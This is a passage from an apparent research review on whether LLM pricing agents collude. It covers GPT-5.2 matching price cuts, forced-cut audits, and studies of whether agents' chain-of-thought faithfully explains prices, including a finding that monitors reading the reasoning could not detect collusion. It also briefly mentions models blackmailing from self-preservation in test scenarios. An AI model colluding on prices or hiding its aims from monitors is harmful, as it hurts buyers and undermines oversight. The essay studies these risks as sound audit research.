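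The advice to keep pace with rising prices could help to sustain high ones. But two sellers cannot both follow the advice to avoid ties and avoid being the more expensive. If both tried to follow it strictly, they would keep undercutting each other. None of the advice that Tian prints mentions retaliation against a price cut.

Optimisation had little effect on total profit, which did not differ significantly from the start in any round. But each seller's profit moved closer to its own share of the monopoly profit. For example, suppose the monopoly profit is 33.75 per seller, and the two sellers earn 40 and 20. Their distances from the monopoly profit are 6.25 and 13.75, or 20 in total. If they later earn 30 each, the total distance falls to 7.5, although their joint profit is still 60.

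The improvement by the third round had a p-value of 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time. If Tian compared all three later rounds with the start, a standard correction for multiple comparisons would raise that figure to about 9%. Tian also says prices were substantially more stable after optimisation, but supports this with price charts rather than a measure of how much prices varied.

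The optimised agents then competed in four new markets with different demand parameters, where Tian again found stable prices above the competitive level. The advice contains no numbers and, as one would expect, does not appear to depend on the details of the training markets. However, the new markets used the same model and type of demand as the training markets, and unoptimised GPT-5.2 agents also price above the competitive level. The experiment is therefore better evidence that optimisation evens out the sellers' profits than that it raises the prices buyers pay.

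### Personas, risk and business language

An operator can also give an agent a character. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, tried this with an early version of GPT-4 in a market where the competitive price was 6 and the monopoly price was 8. They compared agents encouraged to "actively explore" prices, agents told to price aggressively, and agents given neither instruction.

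In two runs of 800 rounds, the active agents settled on prices of around 7. At that price each seller earns 3,500 per round, compared with 3,200 under competition and 3,600 at the monopoly price. The aggressive agents alternated between high prices and price wars for 2,000 rounds without settling. The agents without a persona hardly explored in 400 rounds. Han and colleagues ran the aggressive and no-persona versions only once each with this set-up, so the differences could partly be chance. They also reminded all the agents that the game was not zero-sum and that the goal was not to beat the other player, which may itself have encouraged the agents to tolerate a rival's high price.

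The evidence on instructions about risk comes from auctions. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests several models in sealed-bid auctions where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bid affects whether the bidder wins but not what it pays, so the best bid is what the item is worth to the bidder, whatever its attitude to risk. Telling the models to be risk-averse nevertheless lowered their bids from an average of 2.67 below the item's value to 4.71 below. Telling them to seek risk led Claude 3.5 Haiku to bid 8.40 above the item's value, although other models reacted less.

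*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) studies agents that act as sellers and set a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. Agents told to seek risk set higher reserves, which makes sense because a high reserve can bring a better price or no sale. Agents told to avoid risk behaved much like those given neither instruction, so these models may be cautious by default. Neither experiment involves sellers who compete repeatedly, but both suggest that a line about risk in a pricing prompt could change prices, and not necessarily in a way that the stated attitude justifies.

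Ordinary business language may matter as well. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Jain and Kiran (2025) had two Google Gemini agents choose how much to produce of two products. In one version, the agents had instructions to "dominate the market", use aggressive tactics and outperform the rival firm. In the other, the instructions were about efficient decisions and balancing supply and demand. Each firm took over one product after two rounds with the efficiency wording, but the firms had only partly specialised after five rounds with the competitive wording.

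Jain and Kiran suggest that efficiency language makes dividing the market look like the obvious solution and helps agents communicate more clearly. The second suggestion is hard to reconcile with the design, since each agent saw only its own instructions and market data. The experiment is also very small. Each version lasted ten rounds, and Jain and Kiran mention no repeated runs and give no competitive benchmark for prices or profits.

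Jain and Kiran's two versions of the instructions differ in the agents' goal as well as in vocabulary. A firm that wants to outperform its rival may accept a lower profit if the rival loses even more, while a firm that wants to maximise its own profit would not. The agents may therefore have specialised more slowly under the competitive wording simply because they were pursuing the goal they had been given.

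## Do the agents punish price cuts, or do they price high by default?

Suppose two agents both charge 1.81, three quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Prices, sales and profits are the same whether the agents stay there because of a threat of punishment or because they price high by default. The two explanations differ in how an agent would respond to a price cut, which can't be observed unless one of them cuts its price.

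Some experiments still measure collusion by outcomes. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compares nine models by their profit index, which it calls a "collusiveness score", and treats a negative score as destructive competition. But a negative score can also result from prices that are too high. When Tran and Yu gave the profit text to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its profit index was −1.34 but its price index was 3.89, which means it charged far more than a monopolist would. A high score also doesn't show that agents would punish price cuts. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning sellers keep prices high without any punishment in their strategies.

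### What the price record can show

Fish and colleagues looked for punishment in the prices that their GPT-4 agents had actually charged. They fitted the equation

$$p_{i,t}=k_i+\gamma\,p_{i,t-1}+\theta\,p_{j,t-1}+\varepsilon_{i,t}$$

where $p_{i,t}$ is a seller's price in period $t$, $p_{j,t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier, $k_i$ is a constant for each seller in each run, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\gamma$ measures how sticky a seller's own price is, and $\theta$ measures how far it follows its rival. They left out the first 100 periods, so that every prompt held a full price record, and had 2,100 observations for each text. Standard errors are in brackets.

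| | Profit text | Undercutting text |
|---|---|---|
| Own last price ($\gamma$) | 0.484 (0.102) | 0.280 (0.083) |
| Rival's last price ($\theta$) | 0.103 (0.046) | 0.022 (0.013) |

With the profit text, a rival's price cut of 0.10 is followed by a fall of about 0.01 in the seller's own price in the next period. Because prices are sticky, about half of that fall remains one period later. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment that fade over several periods. They also find that the reward and punishment are stronger with the profit text, which had produced the higher prices.

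The evidence for a difference between the texts is weaker than the table suggests. The two values of $\theta$ differ by 0.08, and with these standard errors a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Experimentation could also explain the gap. The undercutting text encourages risky experiments, and one-off experiments make a seller's prices less sticky and less closely tied to its rival's.

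The more serious objection is that a seller not trying to punish price cuts also follows its rival's price. In this market, it changes its own price by roughly 0.4 for each unit change in its rival's. If it assumed that its rival would repeat its last price, its $\theta$ would be about 0.4, four times the figure for GPT-4 with the profit text.

Tran and Yu checked this by rebuilding the original agent with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They told it that only the current period's profit counted, which removes any reason to punish price cuts. The agent's coefficient on the rival's last price was 0.21, twice GPT-4's.

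The regression gave a clearly positive coefficient for an agent that could not have been punishing, and it can also miss real punishment. If the threat of punishment deters every price cut, prices never move and there is no response to estimate. Tran and Yu explicitly told one pair of agents to punish price cuts, and those agents held the monopoly price so steadily that the coefficient was undefined.

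Separating price cuts from price rises doesn't fix the method. In Tran and Yu's runs with GPT-5.2, sellers lowered their prices by 0.44 for each unit a rival cut and raised them by 0.18 for each unit a rival added, as we would expect if they were punishing cuts. But with eight sessions the difference could easily be chance, and a short-sighted version of the same agent also tended to respond more to cuts than to rises.

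### Forcing a seller to cheat

Another way to test for punishment is to force a price cut. Calvano and colleagues had done this with Q-learning sellers, and Tran and Yu adapted the experiment to language models. In a copy of a running market, the program replaces one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. The agents then set their own prices for several more periods in both the copy and the original. Any difference in the rival's price between the two versions is its response to the cut.

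Tran and Yu give both copies the same random seeds, the starting numbers from which a computer generates its random draws, to keep the copies from diverging by chance. When they copied markets without forcing a price cut, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94–98% of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service, which follows seeds only loosely, did so in 23–45%. The estimates for those models are therefore noisier, but not biased in either direction.

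If one of the two sellers charging 1.81 is forced to cut its price by 10%, to 1.63, and then goes back to 1.81, the demand formula gives the profits below.

| | Cheater's price | Rival's price | Cheater's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.81 | 1.81 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| Period of the cut | 1.63 | 1.81 | 36.7 | 23.0 |
| Next period, rival ignores the cut | 1.81 | 1.81 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
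| Next period, rival follows as far as current profit justifies | 1.81 | 1.73 | 28.6 | 35.3 |
| Next period, rival matches the cut | 1.81 | 1.63 | 23.0 | 36.7 |

Tran and Yu measure the response as the fall in the rival's price divided by the size of the cut. After a cut of 0.18, a rival that lowers its price from 1.81 to 1.63 has a response of 1, a full match, and a rival that stays at 1.81 has a response of 0. A rival that lowers its price only as far as current profit justifies has a response of 0.43 at these prices, so a response has to exceed 0.43 to count as punishment.

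The cut earns the cheater an extra 3.9 immediately. If the rival ignores it, the cheater keeps the gain. If the rival matches it, the cheater loses 9.8 in the next period, or 9.3 after discounting at 0.95, and ends up 5.4 worse off, about a quarter of one period's competitive profit. Against a rival that maximizes only its current profit, the cheater roughly breaks even, so an unprofitable cut doesn't by itself show that the rival punished it.

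Matching also costs the rival nothing in this example. The rival earns 36.7 while it matches, more than it earned before the cut. This makes a threat to match much easier to believe than a threat of a ruinous price war.

However, a one-period test can miss profitable deviations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found Q-learning sellers against whom a single cut usually lost money but a better-planned deviation was still profitable. A longer cut would also do badly if the rival kept matching it: with both sellers at 1.63, each earns 28.3, so the cheater would give up 4.5 in every period after the first. But Tran and Yu forced only one-period cuts, so they did not test whether the rival would keep matching.

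They ran several checks to help interpret the forced-cut result. They used the short-sighted agent as a placebo, and they multiplied all money amounts by ten to detect agents following fixed rules, since any true equilibrium keeps the same index after rescaling. They also tested agents that were certain to punish. Qwen3-8B, instructed to hold the monopoly price and answer a cut by charging the competitive price, cut its own price by 1.72 for each unit of the cheater's cut. The figure is above 1 because the punisher drops its price further than the cheater did. The cheater lost more than two periods' worth of competitive profit, so the test does detect punishment by a language model when it occurs.

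### High prices with nothing behind them

Tran and Yu first tested six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their own prompt, they told the models to maximize total profit and did not mention collusion or punishment. They ran one model both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The last column of the table gives the rival's response per unit of the price cut, for which the benchmark is about 0.3 to 0.4.

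| Model | Price index | Price index, amounts ×10 | Price index, short-sighted goal | Rival's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | −0.54 | 0.02 |

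(The response for OLMo-2-13B is to a 10% cut. The others are to the cut that would earn the cheater most in that period, and the reasoning row shows the first of two runs.)

Most of the rivals hardly reacted when the other seller undercut them, although several of these pairs look like cartels judged by prices alone. Only Qwen3-32B followed a cut by more than current profit would justify. Its short-sighted version also followed, by 0.48, so it seems to track its rival's price whether or not it gains from doing so.

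Most of the models priced about as high under the short-sighted goal, which told them to ignore future profit, so fear of a future price war cannot explain their high prices. OLMo-2-13B was an exception, with a price that fell well below the competitive level.

Many of the prices depended on the currency scale. With a unit cost of 1, Phi-4's index of 0.85 corresponds to a price of about 1.86, close to the monopoly price. With a unit cost of 10, its price was about 14.3, slightly below the competitive level of 14.7, although only the size of the numbers in the prompt had changed. The same change moved the index of every agent in the table except Qwen3-4B. Tran and Yu call this anchoring. Fish and colleagues used three currency scales in their runs, which at least keeps any single scale from driving their averages.

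Qwen3-8B agents without reasoning priced high by default and missed an easy profit from undercutting, rather than sharing a monopoly profit as a cartel would. When the program forced one of these agents to undercut, the agent gained 3.83 times a period's competitive profit over seven periods. That gain cannot all have come from the forced period, because even a seller with no rival can earn at most about 2.5 times the competitive profit in one period. The agent must have kept earning more than its unaltered copy afterward, most likely because it kept its price lower after seeing that a cut raised its profit.

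Trading by rule of thumb can look like a cartel in other markets too. Tran and Yu also ran a simulated asset market, in which traders who know an asset's true value profit from it but move the price against themselves if they trade too much. In a cartel of two, each member would trade about half as much as a lone trader. GPT-5.4-nano, with reasoning, traded almost exactly that amount. But with a third trader in the market, it still traded about half its solo amount, whereas a cartel member would have cut back further. Among traders not told to punish deviations, two of 140 forced deviations produced a significant response, about as many as expected by chance. The newer GPT-5.5 traded at the competitive level whether it had one rival or two.

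High prices can also survive constant undercutting. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full price record with one that could not see its rival's prices. The first set a high price, and the second learned how far below it to stay. Occasionally the first cut its own price to win some sales, then raised it again. The researchers call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest" and stress that such price regimes need not be stationary equilibria. Here the high price lets the rival profit from undercutting, which is close to the opposite of punishing it.

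### GPT-5.2 matches price cuts

Tran and Yu then audited the original agent of Fish and colleagues with the profit text. The two gpt-oss models priced near the competitive level, with price indices of 0.13 and 0.15. In response to a 10% price cut, they lowered their own prices by no more than current profit would justify.

With GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, by contrast, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 per unit after a 10% cut, against a benchmark of 0.37. The margin of error is 0.11 if every forced cut counts as a separate observation. Cuts within a session are not independent, but counting each session only once still gives a lower bound of 0.77, twice the benchmark. High reasoning effort alone does not explain this response, because gpt-oss-20b at the same setting lowered its price by only 0.05 per unit.

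GPT-5.2 punishes price cuts, at least short ones, but its punishments did not reliably produce a cartel. The table shows each seller's price index over the last 10 of 100 periods, and average profit over the last 50 as a multiple of the competitive profit.

| Session | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Profit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 1.18 | Still falling |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.15 | Low |
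| 3 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.61 | Above the monopoly price |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.47 | Cartel-like |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 1.18 | Low |
| 6 | 0.70 | 2.60 | 1.29 | Unequal prices |
| 7 | 1.71 | 2.06 | 0.71 | Still falling |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.50 | Cartel-like |

Only sessions 4 and 8 had stable prices between the competitive and monopoly levels and profits close to the monopoly level. Average profit over all eight sessions was 1.14 times the competitive profit, a ratio not significantly above 1. In session 3, both sellers settled at 2.56, where each earned 39% less than it would have by competing. Even so, one seller planned to defend that price by matching any cut below 2.55 and then raising its price again.

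These sessions also help explain the odd averages in Fish and colleagues' own GPT-5.2 runs. Those averages could come from prices far above the monopoly level or from sellers charging very different prices, and both occurred here.

The average response might have come mostly from sessions that did not resemble a cartel. Tran and Yu therefore rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions as they stood in the final period and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts in full, lowering its price by 0.99 per unit of the cut in one session and 1.01 in the other. In session 4, both sellers returned to 1.81 in the next period after five of the six cuts, much as in the worked example.

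The researchers then changed only the goal in session 4, so that it covered just the current period. The agents kept the same price record and the same notes, including a written plan to match cuts. Over four forced cuts, the average response fell to 0.40, about what current profit alone would justify. This is the best evidence that the matching was strategic, because an agent that copied its rival's price or followed its notes should have matched under both goals. GPT-5.2's prices also depended on whether the goal included future profit. In six full sessions with the current-period goal, the average price index was 0.01.

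The evidence for punishment is the size of the response. The cheater's profits would not have shown it, because the cuts lowered them by almost the same amount under both goals: 0.28 of a period's competitive profit in session 4 with the long-run goal, and 0.29 with the short-sighted one. Part of that loss came from changes in the cheater's own later prices.

Eight sessions is a small sample, and Tran and Yu chose which two to re-test after seeing their prices. The sessions were a third as long as the originals, and two of them had not settled, so more of them might have ended in a cartel or in competition if they had run for 300 periods. A test based on one period would miss an agent that punishes only long or deep cuts. Tran and Yu did not test GPT-4, any Claude or Gemini model, or agents that use tools. They warn that their findings "do not show that LLM agents cannot collude" and are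 not evidence that deployed systems are safe.

### Fear without a threat

The original finding that GPT-4 agents set high prices still holds, and those prices still count as autonomous algorithmic collusion in the broad sense. The regression adds little to this finding, because it fits a seller that punishes price cuts and a seller that doesn't care about the future equally well.

Fish and colleagues also found that an agent charged slightly more when they added a worry about price wars to its notes, which suggests that fear of retaliation helped keep prices up. But a seller can fear a price war that its rival would never start. Tran and Yu produced such sellers by training a small model against a rival that copied its prices. When the model was then paired with itself, prices stayed high, yet neither copy responded when the other cut its price. GPT-4 may also have ignored cuts, or it may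 have matched them as GPT-5.2 does. Fish and colleagues could have tested this by forcing a price cut, since they could already reset their runs to any period.

Keppo and colleagues doubt that the mechanism matters much, since high prices hurt buyers either way. They argue that outcomes are the only feasible diagnostic for now because the models are so opaque. They also point out that enforcement against human collusion targets conduct rather than thoughts. That last point seems right, but it supports using the forced-cut test. Whether a seller matches a lower price is conduct, and researchers can observe it in the test without interpreting the model's reasoning.

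Whether agents punish price cuts or price high by default matters to buyers once a competitor tries a lower price. If an agent matches the cut at once, the competitor gains for only one period, much as it would against a shop that promises to match any lower price. An agent that only prices high by default does not discourage cuts in this way, but high prices could still last if every firm used the same model and none of them tried lower prices.

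If an agent prices high by default, the remedy is to correct its picture of the market, for example by changing how the prompt presents prices and sales, or by replacing the model. This would not stop GPT-5.2's matching, which may depend on understanding the market quite well, but changing the agent's goal did. Tran and Yu note that the contrast between default pricing and punishment is therefore less sharp than it is with human cartels, since one sentence was enough to switch the punishment off. But two firms whose agents had that sentence would earn only the competitive profit, so neither has an obvious reason to add it voluntarily.

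To find out which remedy applies, an investigator needs a market that can be copied. For an agent already in use, Tran and Yu suggest running it in a replica of its market. Alternatively, they suggest forcing price cuts in some real markets and comparing them with similar ones, though this gives less precise results.

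## Does what the agents write explain the prices they set?

The forced-cut test needs a market that an investigator can copy. Text is easier to collect, because the agents in these experiments usually write out plans or reasoning along with each price. If that text explained the prices, an investigator could read it to learn why a price was high, without running a test. Fish and colleagues had about 25,000 plans from their GPT-4 agents, one per agent per period over 42 runs. They first tallied the content of the plans, then changed the text to see whether the prices changed.

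### What GPT-4 wrote about price wars

Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, only 239 (about 0.3%) contained "price war" or "pricing war".

An agent might mention a price war because it plans to start one, so Fish and colleagues sorted the 239 sentences by meaning. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (here 3,072 of them) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They averaged the lists for four sentences about avoiding a price war, did the same for four about starting one, and checked which average each sentence was closer to. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the average for avoiding a price war. The method sorted all 14 test sentences correctly, but this was a weak test because eight of them had been used to compute the averages. The result is still believable, given typical sentences such as "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the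 risk of an unhealthy price war".

Agents given the profit text, which had led to higher prices, wrote 60% of the 221 sentences about price wars but only 49% of all sentences. This fits the idea that worry about price wars keeps prices up, but the results for the discounting text do not. Agents given that text wrote about 13 price-war sentences per 1,000 plans, compared with 11 for the profit text and 8 for the undercutting text. Yet their prices were almost the same as with the undercutting text.

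Fish and colleagues sorted all the agents' sentences into 20 groups, which separated plans to undercut from plans to keep a profitable price range. One group also includes some plans to lower production costs, which the agents could not do. One agent planned to "coordinate with the production team", although there wasn't one. Some of the agents' writing was evidently stock business language unrelated to the price.

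The plans also differ on how to respond to a price cut. One agent planned to price more aggressively if its competitor's price fell far enough, while another decided that large cuts by its competitor should not influence its own price much.

### Replacing the plan

Word counts cannot show whether a plan affects the price or merely accompanies it. Fish and colleagues tested this with a method they call implantation:

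1. Return a finished run to its state just before one of periods 2 to 13.
2. Replace one agent's plan with a sentence chosen from the plans in the experiment.
3. Erase the agent's other notes, its "insights", in case they contradict the new plan.
4. Let the model set a price, and compare it with the price the agent originally set in that period.

They did this for both agents in all 42 runs. The three sentences about avoiding price wars gave 3,024 new prices, and the four about undercutting gave 4,032. The table shows the average change in price.

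| Implanted plan | Profit text | Undercutting text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

Fish and colleagues put each overall change at about 5% of the monopoly markup (the monopoly price minus the unit cost), but the markup is 0.925, so 4% is closer. Prices moved in the direction a person reading the sentences would expect, which is good evidence that the plans affect prices.

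The experiment is weaker evidence about price wars in particular. Each implantation added a sentence but also removed the agent's own plan and insights, and Fish and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the combined effect. If erasing the old notes raises the price by 0.039 whatever replaces them, then the price-war sentences did nothing and the undercutting sentences lowered the price by 0.077. If the effects simply add up, the erasure cancels out of the difference between the two rows, so the 0.077 is more trustworthy than either figure alone. Implanting a neutral sentence would have shown how much of that difference came from each kind of sentence.

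The price-war sentences had less effect with the profit text, and Fish and colleagues infer that those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. But switching from an undercutting plan to a price-war plan had a similar effect with both texts, so the agents seem to have been about equally responsive. The difference was in the notes that the implantation removed, which had apparently kept prices about 0.03 higher with the profit text than with the undercutting text. Worry about price wars could explain why, but so could something as simple as a remembered price range.

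The effect is also small compared with the gap between the average price and the competitive level, which was 0.216 with the undercutting text. Even replacing an undercutting plan with a price-war plan changes the price by little more than a third of that gap, and very few of the original plans mentioned price wars. But the experiment measured only one price after each change. A worry about price wars that stayed in the agent's notes for many periods could have a larger effect, especially if the rival followed the price up. The effect could also be smaller later in a run, when the agent can base its decision on 100 periods of prices.

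An implanted sentence may also be one that the model would never have written in that situation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) recommend resampling instead, which means having the model rewrite its reasoning many times and selecting the versions with the desired content. They used resampling to study models that blackmail in test scenarios, and found that the models' sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether they did so. Resampling would be slow with GPT-4 sellers, since fewer than one plan in 100 mentions a price war, but it would be practical with a model that often writes about price wars.

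### Price-war talk and actual retaliation

GPT-5.2 is such a model. Tran and Yu searched their pricing agents' responses for "price war" and for words beginning with "retaliat". They had also forced price cuts on the same agents. The table shows both results. The last column shows how much the rival's price fell per unit of the cut, which would be about 0.3 to 0.4 for a seller that cared only about current profit.

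| Agent | Responses with these words | Response to a cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2, current-period goal | 2% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning | 15% | 0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 9% | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to punish | 0% | 1.72 |

(The GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss rows use a 10% cut, and the others use the cut that would earn the cheater most in that period.)

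What GPT-5.2 wrote was consistent with how it set prices. When future profit counted, it often mentioned price wars, and it fully matched competitors' price cuts. When only current profit counted, it rarely mentioned price wars and followed cuts only about as far as that goal would justify. The open models' writing did not match their pricing. Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned price wars fairly often but followed cuts no further than current profit would justify. It still mentioned price wars in 9% of responses when its goal excluded future profit. Mistral-7B ignored cuts almost completely.

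The agent in the last row punished most strongly but never used the words, so a keyword search would have missed it. This is probably because its pair held the monopoly price throughout the main run, leaving nothing to retaliate against. Searches can also raise false alarms. In the 382,700 notes and reasoning texts from uninstructed agents in the trading experiment, all 48 uses of "punish" referred to the market's reaction, not to another trader.

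Looking for rules in the plans is more informative than counting words. Tran and Yu found a rule to match a rival's lower price, at least within some price range, in 9 of GPT-5.2's 16 final plans, compared with 6 of 40 for gpt-oss-20b. One GPT-5.2 agent told itself to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)". But having a rule did not determine where prices settled. Both sellers had a rule for answering price cuts in session 8, which looked like a cartel, and in session 5, where prices ended near the competitive level. An agent also did not necessarily follow its written rule. GPT-5.2 stopped matching cuts in full when only its goal changed and its plan stayed the same.

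### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

Lee and Park tried to score how well agents' written reasoning matches the prices they set, using two measures across nine models. The agents wrote a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning before the answer) in each of 300 rounds. The markets had two or three sellers.

The first, structural faithfulness, compares the causes that an agent names with the causes that appear in the data. A second language model lists the cause-and-effect claims in the agent's reasoning, and a claim counts if it appears in at least 5 of the 300 rounds. For the data, Lee and Park mainly use Granger causality: one variable Granger-causes another if its past values improve a prediction based on the other's own past. They add a second statistical method that can also find links within a round. They then compare the links among four variables, namely the agent's price,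 its rival's price, and the agent's sales and profit:

$$C=\frac{3J+2\varphi+1}{6}$$

Here $J$ is the number of links found in both the reasoning and the data, divided by the number found in either, and $\varphi$ is the share of the common links that have the same direction in both. Suppose the agent names five links, the data contain four, and three are common to both, two of them with the same direction. Then $J$ is 3/6, $\varphi$ is 2/3, and the score is 0.64, where 1 is complete agreement.

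The second measure, intent faithfulness, labels the text of each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its wording. It labels each price as competitive if it is below the rival's last price, cooperative if above it, and neutral if about equal. The intent gap compares the overall proportions of these labels in the text and in the prices, from 0 if the proportions are identical to 1 if the text and prices share no labels.

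| Model, two sellers | Profit index | Structural score | Intent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

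Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned nearly the monopoly profit and had one of the lowest structural scores, while GPT-5 had the highest structural score and also earned more than the competitive profit. Lee and Park conclude that faithful reasoning does not guarantee competitive pricing, and that monitoring an agent's reasoning cannot be the only safeguard.

The conclusion is sensible, but the numbers supporting it are unreliable. Lee and Park report a rank correlation of −0.30 between profit and structural score, but the averages in the table give +0.50. With nine models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. Their printed benchmark profits are also too low for this market. If they used those figures, GPT-5's profit index should be about 0.30, although the order of the models would not change.

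In markets with three sellers, Lee and Park score how well the rivals each agent mentions match those whose past prices help predict its own. GPT-5 again scored highest of the eight models tested, at 0.59, and Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.41. But Lee and Park report a score of 0.68 for one GPT-5 run in which all six possible links between sellers appeared in both the text and the price data, although their formula gives 1.

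More fundamentally, the scores may not measure whether the agents' stated reasons explain their prices. Granger causality tests can detect influence only when prices change. In the three-seller run that Lee and Park plot, Sonnet 4.5 settled near the monopoly price within 20 rounds and stayed there, so even if it was watching its rivals, the data would show little sign of it. Its low structural score may reflect stable prices rather than false reasons. Some of the links also describe the market rather than the agent's decision. For example, an agent can correctly write that its price affects its sales without revealing why it chose that price. Finally, the comparison leaves out claims about price-war risk and long-term cooperation, because no column of data corresponds to them.

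The intent measure has a similar weakness. If two sellers wrote about cooperation in every round while both held the monopoly price, their prices would count as neutral and their intent gap would be 1, the worst possible score. The open models never used cooperative language, so any price above the rival's widened their gap.

Lee and Park acknowledge that three categories of intent can merge different motives, and that comparing only four variables discards some of the claims in the models' reasoning. They also warn against comparing scores between the two market sizes, and note that they tested only identical firms. When they checked the claim-extraction model on 40 reasoning texts, 119 of the 137 links it found were correct, and most of the errors were links with the wrong cause.

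Their study also doesn't test whether someone reading the agents' reasoning could tell if they were colluding. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* comes closer. It reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents were steered towards either collusion or competition, and that another language model couldn't tell from their reasoning.

### Using the notes in an audit

Tran and Yu recommend treating what agents write as a hypothesis to test, and the notes can make such a test much more precise. For example, the GPT-5.2 seller that planned to defend a price of 2.56 by matching cuts below 2.55 also wrote that it would stop once the rival had priced at 2.55 or above for two rounds in a row. An auditor could force the rival to cut once to 2.55 and once to 2.50, then check whether the seller responds only to the second cut and stops when it said it would. Without the plan,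 finding that threshold would take many more forced cuts.

If the notes contain no such rule, the auditor still has to run the test, as the silent punisher shows. Asking the model can't replace the test either. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a seller to collude if it helped set prices. It answered that it would not, but in their experiments, agents built on an earlier version of GPT-4 had priced well above the competitive level.

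## How do these agents differ from earlier algorithms that learn by trial and error?

Before language models, most experiments on pricing algorithms used Q-learning sellers. A Q-learning seller stores a number for every price it could charge in every situation, so an experimenter can read its whole strategy, although it writes no notes and gives no reasons. Economists still disagree about whether these sellers punish price cuts, and their disagreement affects how to interpret the forced-cut test when the seller is a language model.

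### How a Q-learner sets a price

In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each seller chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states. Its table has a cell for each price in each state, 3,375 in all. Each cell holds an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the prices with the highest estimates afterwards.

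After each period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,p)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,p)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{p'}Q_{\text{old}}(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the state, $p$ the price charged, $\pi$ the profit earned, $s'$ the next state and $\delta$ the discount factor (0.95). The learning rate $\alpha$ (0.15 in the main experiment) sets how much the latest result affects the updated estimate.

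Suppose both sellers charged 1.70 last period, and the cell for charging 1.66 next holds 560. The seller charges 1.66, its rival stays at 1.70, and the seller earns 31.3. If the best cell in the new state holds 580, the updated value is 0.85 × 560 + 0.15 × (31.3 + 0.95 × 580) = 563.3, slightly higher than before. But if the rival has tended to charge low prices after such a cut, the best cell in the new state might hold only 540. The same cut, with the same immediate profit, then lowers the value to 557.6. A Q-learner can learn to avoid undercutting this way without any concept of a rival or a price war.

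A seller also picks some prices at random, because it would learn little about the other prices if it always chose the one with the highest value. The probability of a random pick in period $t$ is $e^{-\beta t}$. With the main setting, $\beta=0.000004$, this is about 67% after 100,000 periods and about 2% after a million.

### The experiment of 2020

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and experimentation. They stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Sessions took between about 400,000 and several million periods to reach that point. The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across the settings, and 0.85 in the main one.

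They then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. When the price started at 1.78, the most common starting point, the rival charged about 1.54 in the next period, almost regardless of the size of the cut. The first seller also priced low once it could set its own price again. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the first seller's discounted profit, typically by 3–4%.

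Two controls support the view that this is punishment. Sellers with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Impatient sellers did too, with a profit index of 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35, just below the 0.39 threshold for sustaining the monopoly price. The coarse price list alone could account for up to 0.12 of that index.

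### Too little exploration, too much time

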